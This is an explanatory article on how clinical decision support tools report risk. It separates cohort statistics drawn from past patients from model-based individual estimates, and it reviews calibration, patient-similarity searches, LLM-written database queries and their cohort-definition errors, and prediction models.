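# Cohort statistics and individual predictions in clinical decision support

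## Two kinds of number that look the same

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information about a patient while they are deciding what to do, such as a warning about a drug interaction, a list of possible diagnoses, or a risk of death. Developers increasingly build it with artificial intelligence, and it often gives predictions as percentages. A percentage may describe what happened to a group of past patients, or it may be an estimate computed for the current patient. The two look identical on a screen, but they rest on different evidence and can be wrong in different ways.

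In an invented case, a 75-year-old woman comes to hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Her blood pressure is normal and she has never had cancer. Her doctor asks an AI tool whether she will live three months. The tool could search the hospital's database for women of about her age with the same diagnosis. If it found 200, 36 of whom died within 90 days, it would return 18%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 24%. Or the tool could pass her details to a validated prediction model, which uses her blood pressure and cancer history as well as her age and sex, and might return 9%.

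The figures are made up but plausible. In the registry behind *Long-term mortality in patients with pulmonary embolism*, 13.1% of patients aged 75 and over died within 30 days and 26.9% within a year, and 18% at 90 days falls between the two. The invented model resembles a real one, the Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (PESI). *Diagnostic Performance of Salusins in Acute Pulmonary Embolism* lists age, sex, cancer history and systolic blood pressure among the PESI's inputs.

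The 18% is a cohort statistic, meaning a count, proportion or average that describes what happened to a defined group of past patients. It comes from the records of 200 women and depends on the rules used to select them. It is either true or false of those women, and a colleague could check it by rerunning the search, opening the charts and confirming that 36 of them had died by day 90. What happens to the woman now being treated can't make it wrong, because it describes only those 200 women.

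The 9% is an individual estimate, which is a probability computed for one patient from that patient's own characteristics, usually by a prediction model. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) defines such a model as a formal combination of predictors that converts a patient's values at a given starting point into the risk of a specific endpoint within a specific period. Here the starting point is the diagnosis, the endpoint is death and the period is 90 days. The 9% is based on four facts about her and on the records of the patients used to build the model, quite possibly from other hospitals and other years. Her outcome alone cannot show whether the figure is right, because a 9% risk means that 9 in 100 such patients die and 91 survive.

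People can check a model, but only with data from many patients. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and the frequencies observed among patients given those estimates. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the usual test, which is that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event. To test the invented model, someone would gather the patients to whom it gave roughly 9%, wait 90 days and count the deaths. Some models fail this test. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show a validation of a breast cancer model in which patients with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence had an actual risk of somewhere between about 25% and 45%.

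Discrimination is a separate quality. It measures how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two models of 10-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well (AUROC 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, 0.776 for NICE Framingham), but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the traditional 20% threshold for intervention, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

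A tool can also be calibrated without discriminating between patients. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a weather forecaster who works where it rains half the time and announces 50% every evening. Over the long run his forecasts match how often it rains, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a tool that gave 18% for every 75-year-old woman with a pulmonary embolism might be right on average, but it would not help a doctor tell which of the women were in more danger.

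The 18% and 9% can both be right because the 9% covers only some of the women. Suppose that 120 of the 200 invented women had normal blood pressure and no history of cancer, and that 11 of them died, while 25 of the other 80 died. The two death rates are then about 9% and 31%, and the total is still 36 of 200, or 18%. Both the 9% and the 18% estimate a conditional average, which is the average outcome among people who share stated characteristics. It is written $E[Y \mid X = x]$, where $Y$ is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival, and $x$ is the list of characteristics, which is shorter for the 18%.

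Real patients with pulmonary embolism differ at least this much. *Prognostic Score Model for 30-Day Mortality in Patients with Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) covers 693 patients at two Korean hospitals, 9.4% of whom died within 30 days. Its score gives one point each for a history of cancer, slow clotting on a blood test and a high level of an inflammation marker. Mortality was 2.4% among patients with no points, 7.2% with one, 23.3% with two and 34.4% with three.

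A lower number is not necessarily a more personal one, though. In the same study, 17.7% of patients died within 30 days at the larger hospital where the researchers built the score, compared with 9.4% at the two other hospitals. Both figures are plain cohort statistics for one disease in one country, yet they differ almost as much as the invented 18% and 9%. The invented model might return 9% because this woman belongs to a low-risk group, or because its developers worked with healthier patients than her hospital sees. Park and colleagues had a mild form of this problem at the two other hospitals, where their score predicted average mortality of 11.4%, above the actual 9.4%.

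US regulation already depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for a number. A 2016 law took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on which software qualifies is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. The agency's 2022 guidance did not exempt software that produced a risk probability or risk score. According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the 2026 text drops that language. The clinician's own review may now matter more, and a clinician can't review the basis for "18%" without knowing whether it is a count or a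 forecast.

### What happened, what will happen, and what would happen if

Patients tend to ask several questions at once. Hamoodi, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic factor research*, describe an 80-year-old woman with a painful arthritic hip. She wants to know how the condition usually goes, how it is likely to go for someone of her age and characteristics, and which treatment would do her the most good. Different kinds of study answer these questions. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort the work of data analysis along similar lines, into description, prediction and what they call counterfactual prediction, which includes causal inference. They concede that the boundaries are not always sharp. For the invented patient the division comes out like this:

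| Task | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What happened to women like her? | The count: 36 deaths among 200 |
| Prediction | Will she be alive in three months? | A risk estimate that someone has tested on new patients |
| Causal inference | Would a clot-dissolving drug improve her chances? | A comparison of outcomes with and without the drug, ideally from a randomised trial |

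*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses formulas to show that the two tasks differ in their mathematics as well as their wording. In prediction, the analyst looks for the function $f$ that minimizes the expected error $E[\ell(Y, f(X))]$, where $\ell$ penalizes the distance between the outcome $Y$ and the forecast $f(X)$. In a causal analysis, the target may be the average treatment effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $Y(1)$ is a patient's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ is the same patient's outcome without it. An analyst can observe only one of these outcomes for each patient, so a function can forecast $Y$ very well and still contain no information about the difference between them.

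Hernán and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that predicts which patients with heart failure will die within five years. An earlier stay in hospital may be a useful predictor, but that doesn't mean doctors should stop admitting people. The algorithm identifies patients who are likely to do badly, and the doctor still needs other evidence to tell whether a transplant or a drug would help them.

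Neither number in the invented example measures the effect of treatment. The 200 women received treatment, presumably anticoagulants in nearly every case, and so did the patients used to build the model. Both figures give mortality under the care those patients happened to get. A risk estimate can still inform a treatment decision once a trial has measured the treatment's effect. As Steyerberg and colleagues describe, the usual reasoning is that if a treatment has the same relative benefit at every level of risk (a common assumption that may not hold), its absolute benefit depends on the patient's initial risk. For example, an extra treatment that prevents a third of deaths would save 6 lives per 100 patients at 18% risk, but only 3 at 9%. If the treatment also causes dangerous bleeding, a doctor who takes the cohort's 18% for this woman's own risk could recommend it even though the harm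 would outweigh the benefit at 9%.

### More patients, same open question

The interval of 13% to 24% invites a misreading of its own. For a proportion $\hat{p}$ observed in $n$ patients, the simplest approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

With 36 deaths among 200 women, this gives an interval of 12.7% to 23.3%. Wilson's method, which behaves better in small samples, gives the 13% to 24%. The interval expresses sampling uncertainty, which is how far an estimated average or risk might be off because the data are limited. There is no such uncertainty about what happened to these 200 women, since the database holds all of them. It arises when someone uses the 200 to learn about similar women in general.

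If the search instead found 20,000 women, of whom 3,600 died, the proportion would again be 18%, but the interval would shrink to about 17.5% to 18.5%. The doctor would know the average almost exactly but would know no more than before about whether this woman will die. The reason is outcome variability, which is how much outcomes differ between patients even when the average is known exactly. For a yes-or-no outcome, its variance is $p(1-p)$, here about 0.148, which does not depend on $n$.

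Learning more about each patient can reduce the variance in outcomes, but often not by much. In the invented split above, knowing blood pressure and cancer history removes only about 8% of the original variance, even though the two groups' death rates, 9% and 31%, are far apart. The average variance within the groups is still about 0.136.

Trained researchers have confused the two kinds of uncertainty. In a 2007 argument about scores for predicting violence, Hart and colleagues imagined a card game in which the player wins unless the card is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Over 10,000 deals they put the 95% interval at 74% to 76%, and over 100 deals at 66% to 82%. Then they applied Wilson's method to one deal and got 12% to 99%, which they offered as the margin of error for an individual. Dawid calls this misconceived. The chance of winning was known to be 75% throughout, and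 the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100%, which no interval usefully describes.

Individual estimates also have both layers. In an example from Riley and colleagues, CRASH, a model for traumatic brain injury, estimates that a hypothetical 54-year-old has a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. A larger development dataset would narrow that interval, but the patient's outcome would still be uncertain. Riley and colleagues also suggest how a doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 without giving an interval. The doctor could say that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model leads us to expect 70 to be alive at five years and 30 to have died. They point out that this wording already conveys uncertainty, because nobody knows which group the patient will be in.

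### Both numbers come from groups

That sentence about 100 people describes a group, even though it explains an individual estimate. In *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer*, Moskowitz and Oeffinger (2014) write that if a model returns an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years, a doctor should not tell the patient that she has an 11% chance. The correct reading, they say, is that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop the disease. Other statisticians, including Riley and colleagues, do speak of an individual's risk. The disagreement is mostly over wording, because both sides agree on where the number comes from. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines the estimated risk as the probability of the event in the subgroup with the same predictor values,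 and adds that every person belongs to endlessly many subgroups (the reference class problem).

So the 9% is no more about her individually than the 18% is. Hjollund, Valderas and colleagues (2019), in *Health Data Processes*, describe two routes from past patients to a prognosis. On the model-based route, researchers analyse the data once and publish the result, for example as an equation. On the data-based route, software searches the data each time someone asks, selects past patients who resemble the present one and shows how they fared. The two routes can produce the same figure. If the invented search had also required normal blood pressure and no history of cancer, it would have returned 11 deaths among 120 women, which matches the model's 9%.

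The two numbers still differ in what they were conditioned on and in what has been validated. The search that returned 18% left out two facts that the doctor knew and that matter for survival. Steyerberg and colleagues argue that how researchers derived a model matters little, and that arguably all that matters is external validation, meaning its performance on patients whose data were not used to develop it, preferably in other settings. By that standard, a search could be as credible as a model, but its designers would have to fix the selection rules in advance, run them for thousands of patients whose outcomes they already know, and compare the resulting percentages with the share who died. Without such a test, the 18% accurately describes the patients the search selected, but its accuracy as a forecast is unknown.

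Even a good validation normally shows only that about 9 in 100 of the patients given a 9% risk die. Those patients may include a younger man with cancer as well as the 75-year-old woman without it, so the result doesn't show that 9% is accurate for patients with her particular characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" for agreement between predicted and observed risk for every combination of characteristics, and regard it as utopian. An unvalidated model lacks even the group-level evidence, because although it uses her blood pressure and cancer history, no one has counted how many of the patients it gives a 9% risk go on to die.

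## How a question about one patient becomes a search over past patients

Before the hypothetical search could return 18%, someone had to turn "Will she live three months?" into rules that a database can apply. Those rules select a group of past patients to stand in for her.

*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a query for almost the same patient. Its benchmark, CLINSQL, tests how well language models write queries in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. Annotators wrote 633 clinical questions, each with a reference answer in SQL, to be run on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records from a single health system. One question starts from a 75-year-old woman in hospital with a pulmonary embolism and asks for several results, including 90-day mortality, among female inpatients aged 70 to 80 with the same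 diagnosis, split into five risk groups.

### From her chart to a percentage

The search can use only what the chart contains. The invented woman's chart lists her age, sex, diagnosis, blood pressure and cancer history. It may not mention that she walked two miles a day until last week, or may mention it only in a free-text note, which is harder for software to match than a coded field.

The CLINSQL query uses only some of the recorded features as filters: sex, age and diagnosis. It widens the patient's age of 75 to a range of 70 to 80, which includes more women but makes the group less like her. It ignores blood pressure and uses cancer only in an ad hoc risk score, which gives 20 points for a cancer code, 25 for sepsis, 15 for a heart attack and 10 for chronic kidney disease. The choice of filters can change the answer a great deal, as the death rates of 9% and 31% among the 200 invented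 women suggest.

To select the cohort, the query's author has to define each filter in the database's terms. Here "pulmonary embolism" means any hospital stay with a diagnosis code that begins with I26, or with 415.1 in the older edition of the codes. The code can appear anywhere in the list of diagnoses, so a woman who broke her hip and developed a clot in her second week in the hospital counts the same as one who arrived short of breath. The query also counts hospital stays rather than women, so a woman who had two such stays in the 90 days before she died adds two deaths to the total.

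The search also needs a start date and an outcome window. The CLINSQL query's window runs from admission to 90 days later, so for the woman with the broken hip it starts before the clot does. The doctor wants to know the risk from the time of the question onward. If the doctor asks on the patient's fourth day in hospital, she has already survived the first three days, but the deaths of women in the cohort during those days still raise the percentage. The diagnosis codes used for the risk groups cover the whole stay, so a woman who developed sepsis in her third week can be placed in a high-risk group that nobody could have put her in on the first day.

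The software then divides the number of deaths by the number of stays or, in the invented search, by the number of women. A death from the clot on day 2 and a death from cancer on day 85 each add one to the number of deaths, so the percentage doesn't show when or why anyone died.

The last step is to report the result in a sentence, which a language model may write. "Of 200 women of about her age with this diagnosis, 36 died within 90 days of admission" includes most of the search rules. Shortening this to "Her 90-day mortality is 18%" omits nearly all of them and turns a result about past patients into a statement about her.

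The CLINSQL question is easier than the doctor's. It begins with a 75-year-old patient but requires only group results, and the reference query would be the same if that patient were left out. The question's writer had already chosen the age range, the outcome and the time window. A doctor who types "Will she live three months?" leaves those choices to the software and may never see them.

### The lupus case and what grew out of it

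In the best-known early case, the doctors made these choices themselves. Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011), in *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, describe a 13-year-old girl with lupus, an autoimmune disease, whom they admitted to a children's hospital at Stanford. She was losing a lot of protein in her urine, her pancreas was inflamed, and she had antiphospholipid antibodies, which can promote clotting. Her doctors feared a blood clot, but anticoagulants, which prevent clots, would have raised her risk of bleeding. They found no studies of patients in her situation, and their colleagues reached no consensus. In Digitale's (2011) account for Stanford, the colleagues thought she probably didn't need anticoagulants but had little evidence for this.

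Frankovich searched the records of 98 children with lupus whom her division had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. Ten of them had developed a clot while acutely ill. The work took her less than four hours and produced these counts:

| Feature | Clots among patients with it | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protein loss at any time | 8 of 36 (22%) | 7.8 (1.7 to 50) |
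| Heavy protein loss for more than 60 days | 7 of 23 (30%) | 14.7 (3.3 to 96) |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 (63%) | 11.8 (3.8 to 27) |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 (12%) | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

The team gave the girl an anticoagulant within 24 hours of admission. She didn't develop a clot, and the drug did her no harm. Frankovich and colleagues admit that they may never know whether they made the right decision.

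The search gave the doctors a new reason to worry about clots, but the evidence was thin. The figure of five in eight comes from a very small sample, and its 95% interval by Wilson's method is about 31% to 86%. The table lists each feature separately and doesn't count the children who, like this girl, had all three. None of the figures compare children who received anticoagulants with children who didn't, so the search showed how often clots occurred but not whether the drug would prevent one. Frankovich and colleagues call the search more accurate than doctors' recollection, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

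In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014), Longhurst and two colleagues proposed making such searches available at the point of care. A column on MassDevice describes the button as giving instant access to outcomes, costs and risks for patients who match a given profile.

Stanford's service was slower and relied on people. In *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argue against letting doctors use an automated tool alone, because the records are incomplete and someone has to interpret the analysis. In their example, a doctor asked whether patients with a first, mildly raised result on a blood test for free light chains, which are fragments of antibodies, go on to develop cancer. The team turned this question into a minimum age, numerical ranges for three measurements, a 30-day window on either side of the test for a second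 test, and a list of the codes that count as blood cancer. They found 760 patients with raised results and 1,012 with normal ones, and the raised group developed blood cancer significantly sooner or more often. However, the published definition excludes people with any past cancer from the normal group, but only those with a past *blood* cancer from the raised group. If the team applied these rules as written, the groups differed in more than their test results.

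*Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) reports on the service's first 100 requests. A doctor emailed a question, and a physician trained in informatics interviewed the doctor to settle the population, intervention, comparator, outcome and timeframe. A data specialist built the cohort from Stanford's records of 3.1 million people or from one of two insurance databases, which covered 124 million and 53 million. The interviewer later began running searches during the conversation and suggested that the doctor change any rule that left very few patients, so the final definition depended partly on the available data.

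The team completed 83 of the requests, with a median turnaround of five days and an estimated cost of $550 each. Of these, 48 were purely descriptive and 35 compared treatments. Ten changed a patient's care or the care of future patients, while 52 led to further research. Only four were for a prognosis in a little-studied condition, so most doctors weren't using the service to ask what would happen to one person.

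The Stanford group founded a company, Atropos Health, to offer the service nationally, according to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*. In the company's ChatRWD, a language model handles much of what the interviewer did. It turns a plain-English question into a population, intervention, control and outcome, looks up definitions in a library, and generates code that selects the patients. The user can correct the definitions before separate statistical software runs the study.

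*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatRWD on 50 questions with OpenEvidence, which summarises published research, and three general chatbots (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5). Nine physicians graded the answers and found ChatRWD's relevant and evidence-based for 58% of the questions, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence and 2% to 10% for the chatbots. ChatRWD's lead was widest on questions with no obvious published answer, at 65% to 9%. Where published research existed, the physicians more often thought OpenEvidence's answers were good enough to act on (48%, compared with 37% for ChatRWD).

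Most of the authors worked for Atropos, and the test suited its product, ChatRWD. Every question compared two active treatments and had a clearly definable population and outcome, which is the kind of study ChatRWD was designed to run. The physicians could also tell which system had produced each answer. The chatbots are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. ChatRWD's mistakes are still instructive because most of them were in defining the cohort. In one study its list of migraine medicines included antibiotics, and in another its list of leg operations included arm operations.

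Since then, searches for similar patients have reached mainstream hospital software. Epic, which has 43.7% of the US market for acute-care record systems, runs a pooled database of about 310 million patients. Epic's *Cosmos* describes a tool called Best Care Choices for My Patient, which shows a doctor how similar patients responded to the treatments under consideration. Epic announced a pilot in 2022, starting with high blood pressure, and nearly 60 organisations had the tool by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). In TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026), Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, says the tool also shows how common a diagnosis is among "lookalike patients" and whether other diagnoses are more common for the same presentation.

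TechTarget also reports that some early adopters found the most common drug wasn't the best one for a certain type of patient. That is a causal claim, which a display of similar patients' outcomes can't establish by itself.

Other Cosmos tools make the comparison group easier to see. A condition-specific growth chart compares a child with other children who have the same disease. Look-Alikes connects a doctor with other doctors who may have treated a similar rare case, so it need not produce a percentage. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic plans to add Curiosity, a generative model trained on Cosmos, to its record software in March 2027. Epic's executives say it can answer questions about a population and about a specific patient's future. Doctors could then get cohort statistics and individual estimates from the same product, which may make the two harder to tell apart.

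### When a language model writes the query

ChatRWD's confusion of arms and legs was a coding error, and CLINSQL gives an idea of how often newer models make such errors. For each question, an annotator chose a real patient from MIMIC-IV and wrote something a doctor might ask. The team removed those patients' records from the database before testing. Each of 22 models then wrote a single query, with up to two attempts to repair it if it failed to run.

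GPT-5 graded the results against two checklists. The SQL score covers the code, including whether it selects the right patients and uses the right medical codes. The execution score covers the output, including whether the columns are correct and the values fall within clinically plausible ranges. On both checklists, failing a critical item wipes out the score for that whole part. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

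| Model | Execution, easy | Execution, medium | Execution, hard | Execution, all | SQL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 81.3 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 74.7 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 69.9 | 67.2 | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7 | 68.4 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 45.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 20.9 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest execution score of the 22 models. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, did far worse than the leading general models. All 22 date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher.

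The gap between the last two columns is more worrying than the scores themselves, because a query can return a believable mortality rate from the wrong patients, and a doctor who sees only the rate can't tell. GPT-5-mini's output scored 75%, while its code scored 43%. Some of that gap may be harmless, since differently written queries can find the same patients.

Shen and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-5-mini's answers and traced 54% of the errors to the cohort definition or the codes. Typically the model had replaced specific diagnosis codes with a keyword search, or relaxed a link between two tables, which let in patients who didn't belong. Another 24% were formatting errors, such as a missing column, and 14% were calculation errors, such as a wrong denominator. An overly broad cohort is harder to notice than a missing column because it still produces an ordinary-looking percentage.

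When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the correct diagnosis codes and the expected column names, its execution score on a separate set of questions rose from 75.6% to 85.9% for medium-difficulty questions and from 69.8% to 77.0% for hard ones. Its SQL score on the hard questions rose only to 42.0%, so providing this information solved only part of the problem.

Even the experts' reference queries contain debatable choices. One question, about a 65-year-old man with heart failure, is what the lowest blood sodium on admission was among men with that condition. The reference answer is 120, but the query discards every value below 120 before finding the lowest, presumably to remove typing errors, so it could not have returned a lower value.

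*ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make such choices visible. The system, deployed in the National Health Service in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire, writes a rule in near-English, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide", which other software then converts to SQL. A doctor who can't read SQL can still read the rule and ask for a change. The language model never receives patient data, because the host system runs the query and sends the user a link to the results. Between June 2025 and February 2026, 128 staff used the system in 354 chats, and the practices involved covered 148,319 patients.

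Users asked for lists, counts and distributions, such as the number of patients on semaglutide, not for forecasts. Boyle and colleagues compared the patients the system found with a reference cohort. Across 82 questions based on real requests, the system found an average of 74% of the patients in the reference cohort, and an average of 71% of the patients it returned were correct. These averages may conceal many perfect answers and some complete failures. An early version did worse in long conversations. A search for "diabetes" alone returns 407 stored definitions, and as these accumulated, the combined score for completeness and accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.12. Giving the searches to a second agent with access to an outside medical vocabulary raised the score to 0.75.

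A doctor reading the rule can catch a missing condition or an "or" that should be an "and". The doctor is less likely to catch a bad definition, because the label "Diabetes 2" looks the same whether or not the codes behind it are right.

### What can go wrong when the query is right

Even a correct query can give a misleading answer, because patients drop out of the records. Suppose 30 of the 164 invented women with no recorded death moved away or changed hospitals, so their records stop before day 90. If the query counts them as survivors, it gives a mortality of 18%. If all 30 died by day 90, the true figure is 66 out of 200, or 33%. The CLINSQL reference query counts anyone without a recorded date of death as alive, which gives the lower figure.

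The usual remedy is to count each woman for only as long as her record lasts, which statisticians call censoring. The Kaplan–Meier method then estimates the chance of surviving 90 days as

$$\hat{S}(90) = \prod_{t_i \le 90}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of women who die on day $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still alive and under observation just before. If all 30 women left on the first day, before any deaths, estimated mortality would be 36 out of 170, or 21%. If they left after the last death, it would stay at 18%. The method assumes that the women who leave have the same risk as those who stay. Women who move to a hospice don't.

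Deaths can also go unrecorded when the patient hasn't formally left. A hospital records deaths on its wards, but a death at home may reach the database only if a relative calls or someone links the records to a death register. If the invented hospital captures four in five deaths, the 36 it recorded imply 45 in total, and true mortality is 22.5%. A colleague who checked every chart would still find only the 36.

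A search by diagnosis code can include patients who never had the disease and miss patients who did. Suppose that 20 of the 200 women never had a clot, and that a doctor entered the code only to order a scan. If one of the 20 died, mortality among the women who did have a clot is 35 out of 180, or 19%. A woman who died before anyone scanned her lungs may never have received the code, so the search misses some of the worst cases. Medical Xpress' *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments* (2021) points out that people who receive no health care leave no record of it, so they don't appear in the search at all.

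A badly chosen start date can distort the result more than any of these. If 14 of the 36 deaths occurred in hospital and the query counts from discharge, it misses those 14. The remaining 22 deaths among 186 women give a death rate of 12%, not counting any deaths in the extra days that the later start adds to the end of the window. A related error is to choose patients using events that happened after the start date. If the search includes only women who completed three months of anticoagulants, nobody in the cohort can have died within those three months, and the drug appears to work perfectly.

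Past patients' outcomes also depend on the treatment they received. Frankovich searched for the word "aspirin" to find children with antiphospholipid antibodies, because her hospital gave aspirin to every such patient. In the lupus table, these children's relative risk of clots was 1.0, as if the antibodies made no difference. But aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, so the antibodies may have raised the risk while the treatment lowered it. The figure can't show how the antibodies would affect a child who didn't take aspirin.

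Searches that compare treatments can also mislead because doctors often give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, which can make a useful drug look harmful. Callahan and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching patients on their earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. Their code gave the right answer on all eight artificial datasets they tried first. They then ran it on real Stanford records, using drug-outcome pairs that earlier researchers had listed as unrelated. It found a false association in 27 of 137 pairs (20%) from one list and 7 of 42 (17%) from another. At the threshold they used, chance alone should produce false associations in about 5% of pairs, so most of them probably came from the records and from differences between patients that matching had missed.

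Callahan and colleagues also repeated some treatment comparisons in the two insurance databases. The results agreed with Stanford's for 40 of 59 outcomes in one and 39 of 53 in the other. The paper reports no comparable error rate for the 48 descriptive requests, which are most like the invented search.

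## How a prediction model produces a number for one patient, and how stable it is

The invented patient's 9% comes from a formula that developers fitted to the records of past patients. For a yes-or-no outcome, developers often use logistic regression, as in the CRASH model for brain injury.

### From four facts to 9%

Logistic regression adds up points for a patient's characteristics and converts the total into a probability:

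$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_3x_3 + \beta_4x_4, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each $x$ is one of the patient's values, and each $\beta$ is a coefficient that sets how much that value counts. With invented coefficients, the sum for the 75-year-old woman looks like this:

| Term | Coefficient | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −6.06 | | −6.06 |
| Age, per year | 0.05 | 75 | 3.75 |
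| Male sex | 0.10 | 0 (no) | 0 |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 1.40 | 0 (no) | 0 |
| History of cancer | 1.20 | 0 (no) | 0 |
| Total ($z$) | | | −2.31 |

Putting −2.31 into the second formula gives $1/(1+e^{2.31})$, or 9%.

The total is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving (here 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1). Adding points therefore multiplies the odds, not the risk. A history of cancer would add 1.20 points, multiplying this woman's odds by about 3.3 and raising her risk from 9% to 25%. Being ten years older would raise it from 9% to 14%.

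Software sets the coefficients by searching for the values that make the recorded deaths and survivals most likely, and those values stay fixed until someone updates the model. The model therefore gives the same 9% to every 75-year-old woman with normal blood pressure and no history of cancer, whether she walked two miles a day until last week or hasn't left her bed for a month.

### What patients unlike her contribute

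A search can count only the women who meet every condition. Logistic regression uses everyone in the development data, including men, 40-year-olds and people with cancer, because they all help to determine the coefficients. Statisticians call this borrowing information.

Borrowing information from other patients helps most with rare combinations. Suppose that 8 of the 200 invented women had both low blood pressure and a history of cancer, and that 5 of the 8 died. A search for such women would return 63%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 86%. For a 75-year-old woman with both, the formula gives 57%. Its interval could be much narrower because every patient with low blood pressure contributes to one coefficient and every patient with a history of cancer contributes to the other. The formula would still return 57% if the database contained no woman with both, although the search would then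 have no patients to count.

That 57% is correct, however, only if low blood pressure adds 1.40 points and cancer adds 1.20 regardless of what else is true of the patient. If the combination is more dangerous than the two coefficients imply, 57% is too low, and adding thousands of patients with only one of the conditions won't correct it. A count of women who had both conditions doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is a useful check on the model when there are enough such women.

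Developers can relax the assumption by adding terms for particular combinations of predictors, or by using a more flexible method such as a neural network or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Flexible methods need more data. A model that is too complex for its dataset fits the random noise in it. According to Van Calster and colleagues, such a model usually gives new patients estimates that are too high if their risk is high and too low if their risk is low.

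### Models that simulate the future

Generative models trained on health records arrive at a percentage differently. Two examples are Delphi-2M, trained on the medical histories of volunteers in UK Biobank, and Epic's Curiosity. These models treat a patient's record as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. Given the record so far, the model calculates a probability for each possible next event. Software picks one event at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats this until the simulated record reaches the date of interest.

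For the invented woman, the software might simulate the next 90 days 1,000 times. If she dies in 90 of those simulations, her estimated risk of dying in that period is 9%.

"She died in 90 of 1,000 simulations" is an individual estimate, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a cohort statistic because it sounds like a count of patients. The 1,000 simulated futures are not evidence in the way that 1,000 patients would be. With 1,000 runs, chance alone could move the result between about 7% and 11%. Using 100,000 runs would almost eliminate this noise, but it would only give a more exact calculation of what the model implies, and the model could still be wrong.

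The simulations also reproduce gaps in the records. If a hospital's database misses one death in five, a model trained on it will tend to leave out such deaths too, because it simulates future records.

This kind of model is attractive because it can answer many questions. The same 1,000 futures would also show how often the woman bled or came back to hospital, while the logistic regression can estimate only her risk of death within 90 days. But each new question needs its own validation, because a model that is well calibrated for death may be poorly calibrated for bleeding. If a tool accepts any question, users will soon ask one that nobody has tested.

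### What a validation shows

The model that produced the 9% needs external validation, whatever kind of model it is, and many models would do badly in that test. Riley and colleagues cite a review that judged 545 of 606 prognostic models for Covid-19 to be at high risk of bias, so their reported accuracy was probably too optimistic.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. Mean calibration requires only that the average estimate match the overall rate of the outcome. A tool that gives every woman an estimate of 18% could meet this standard.

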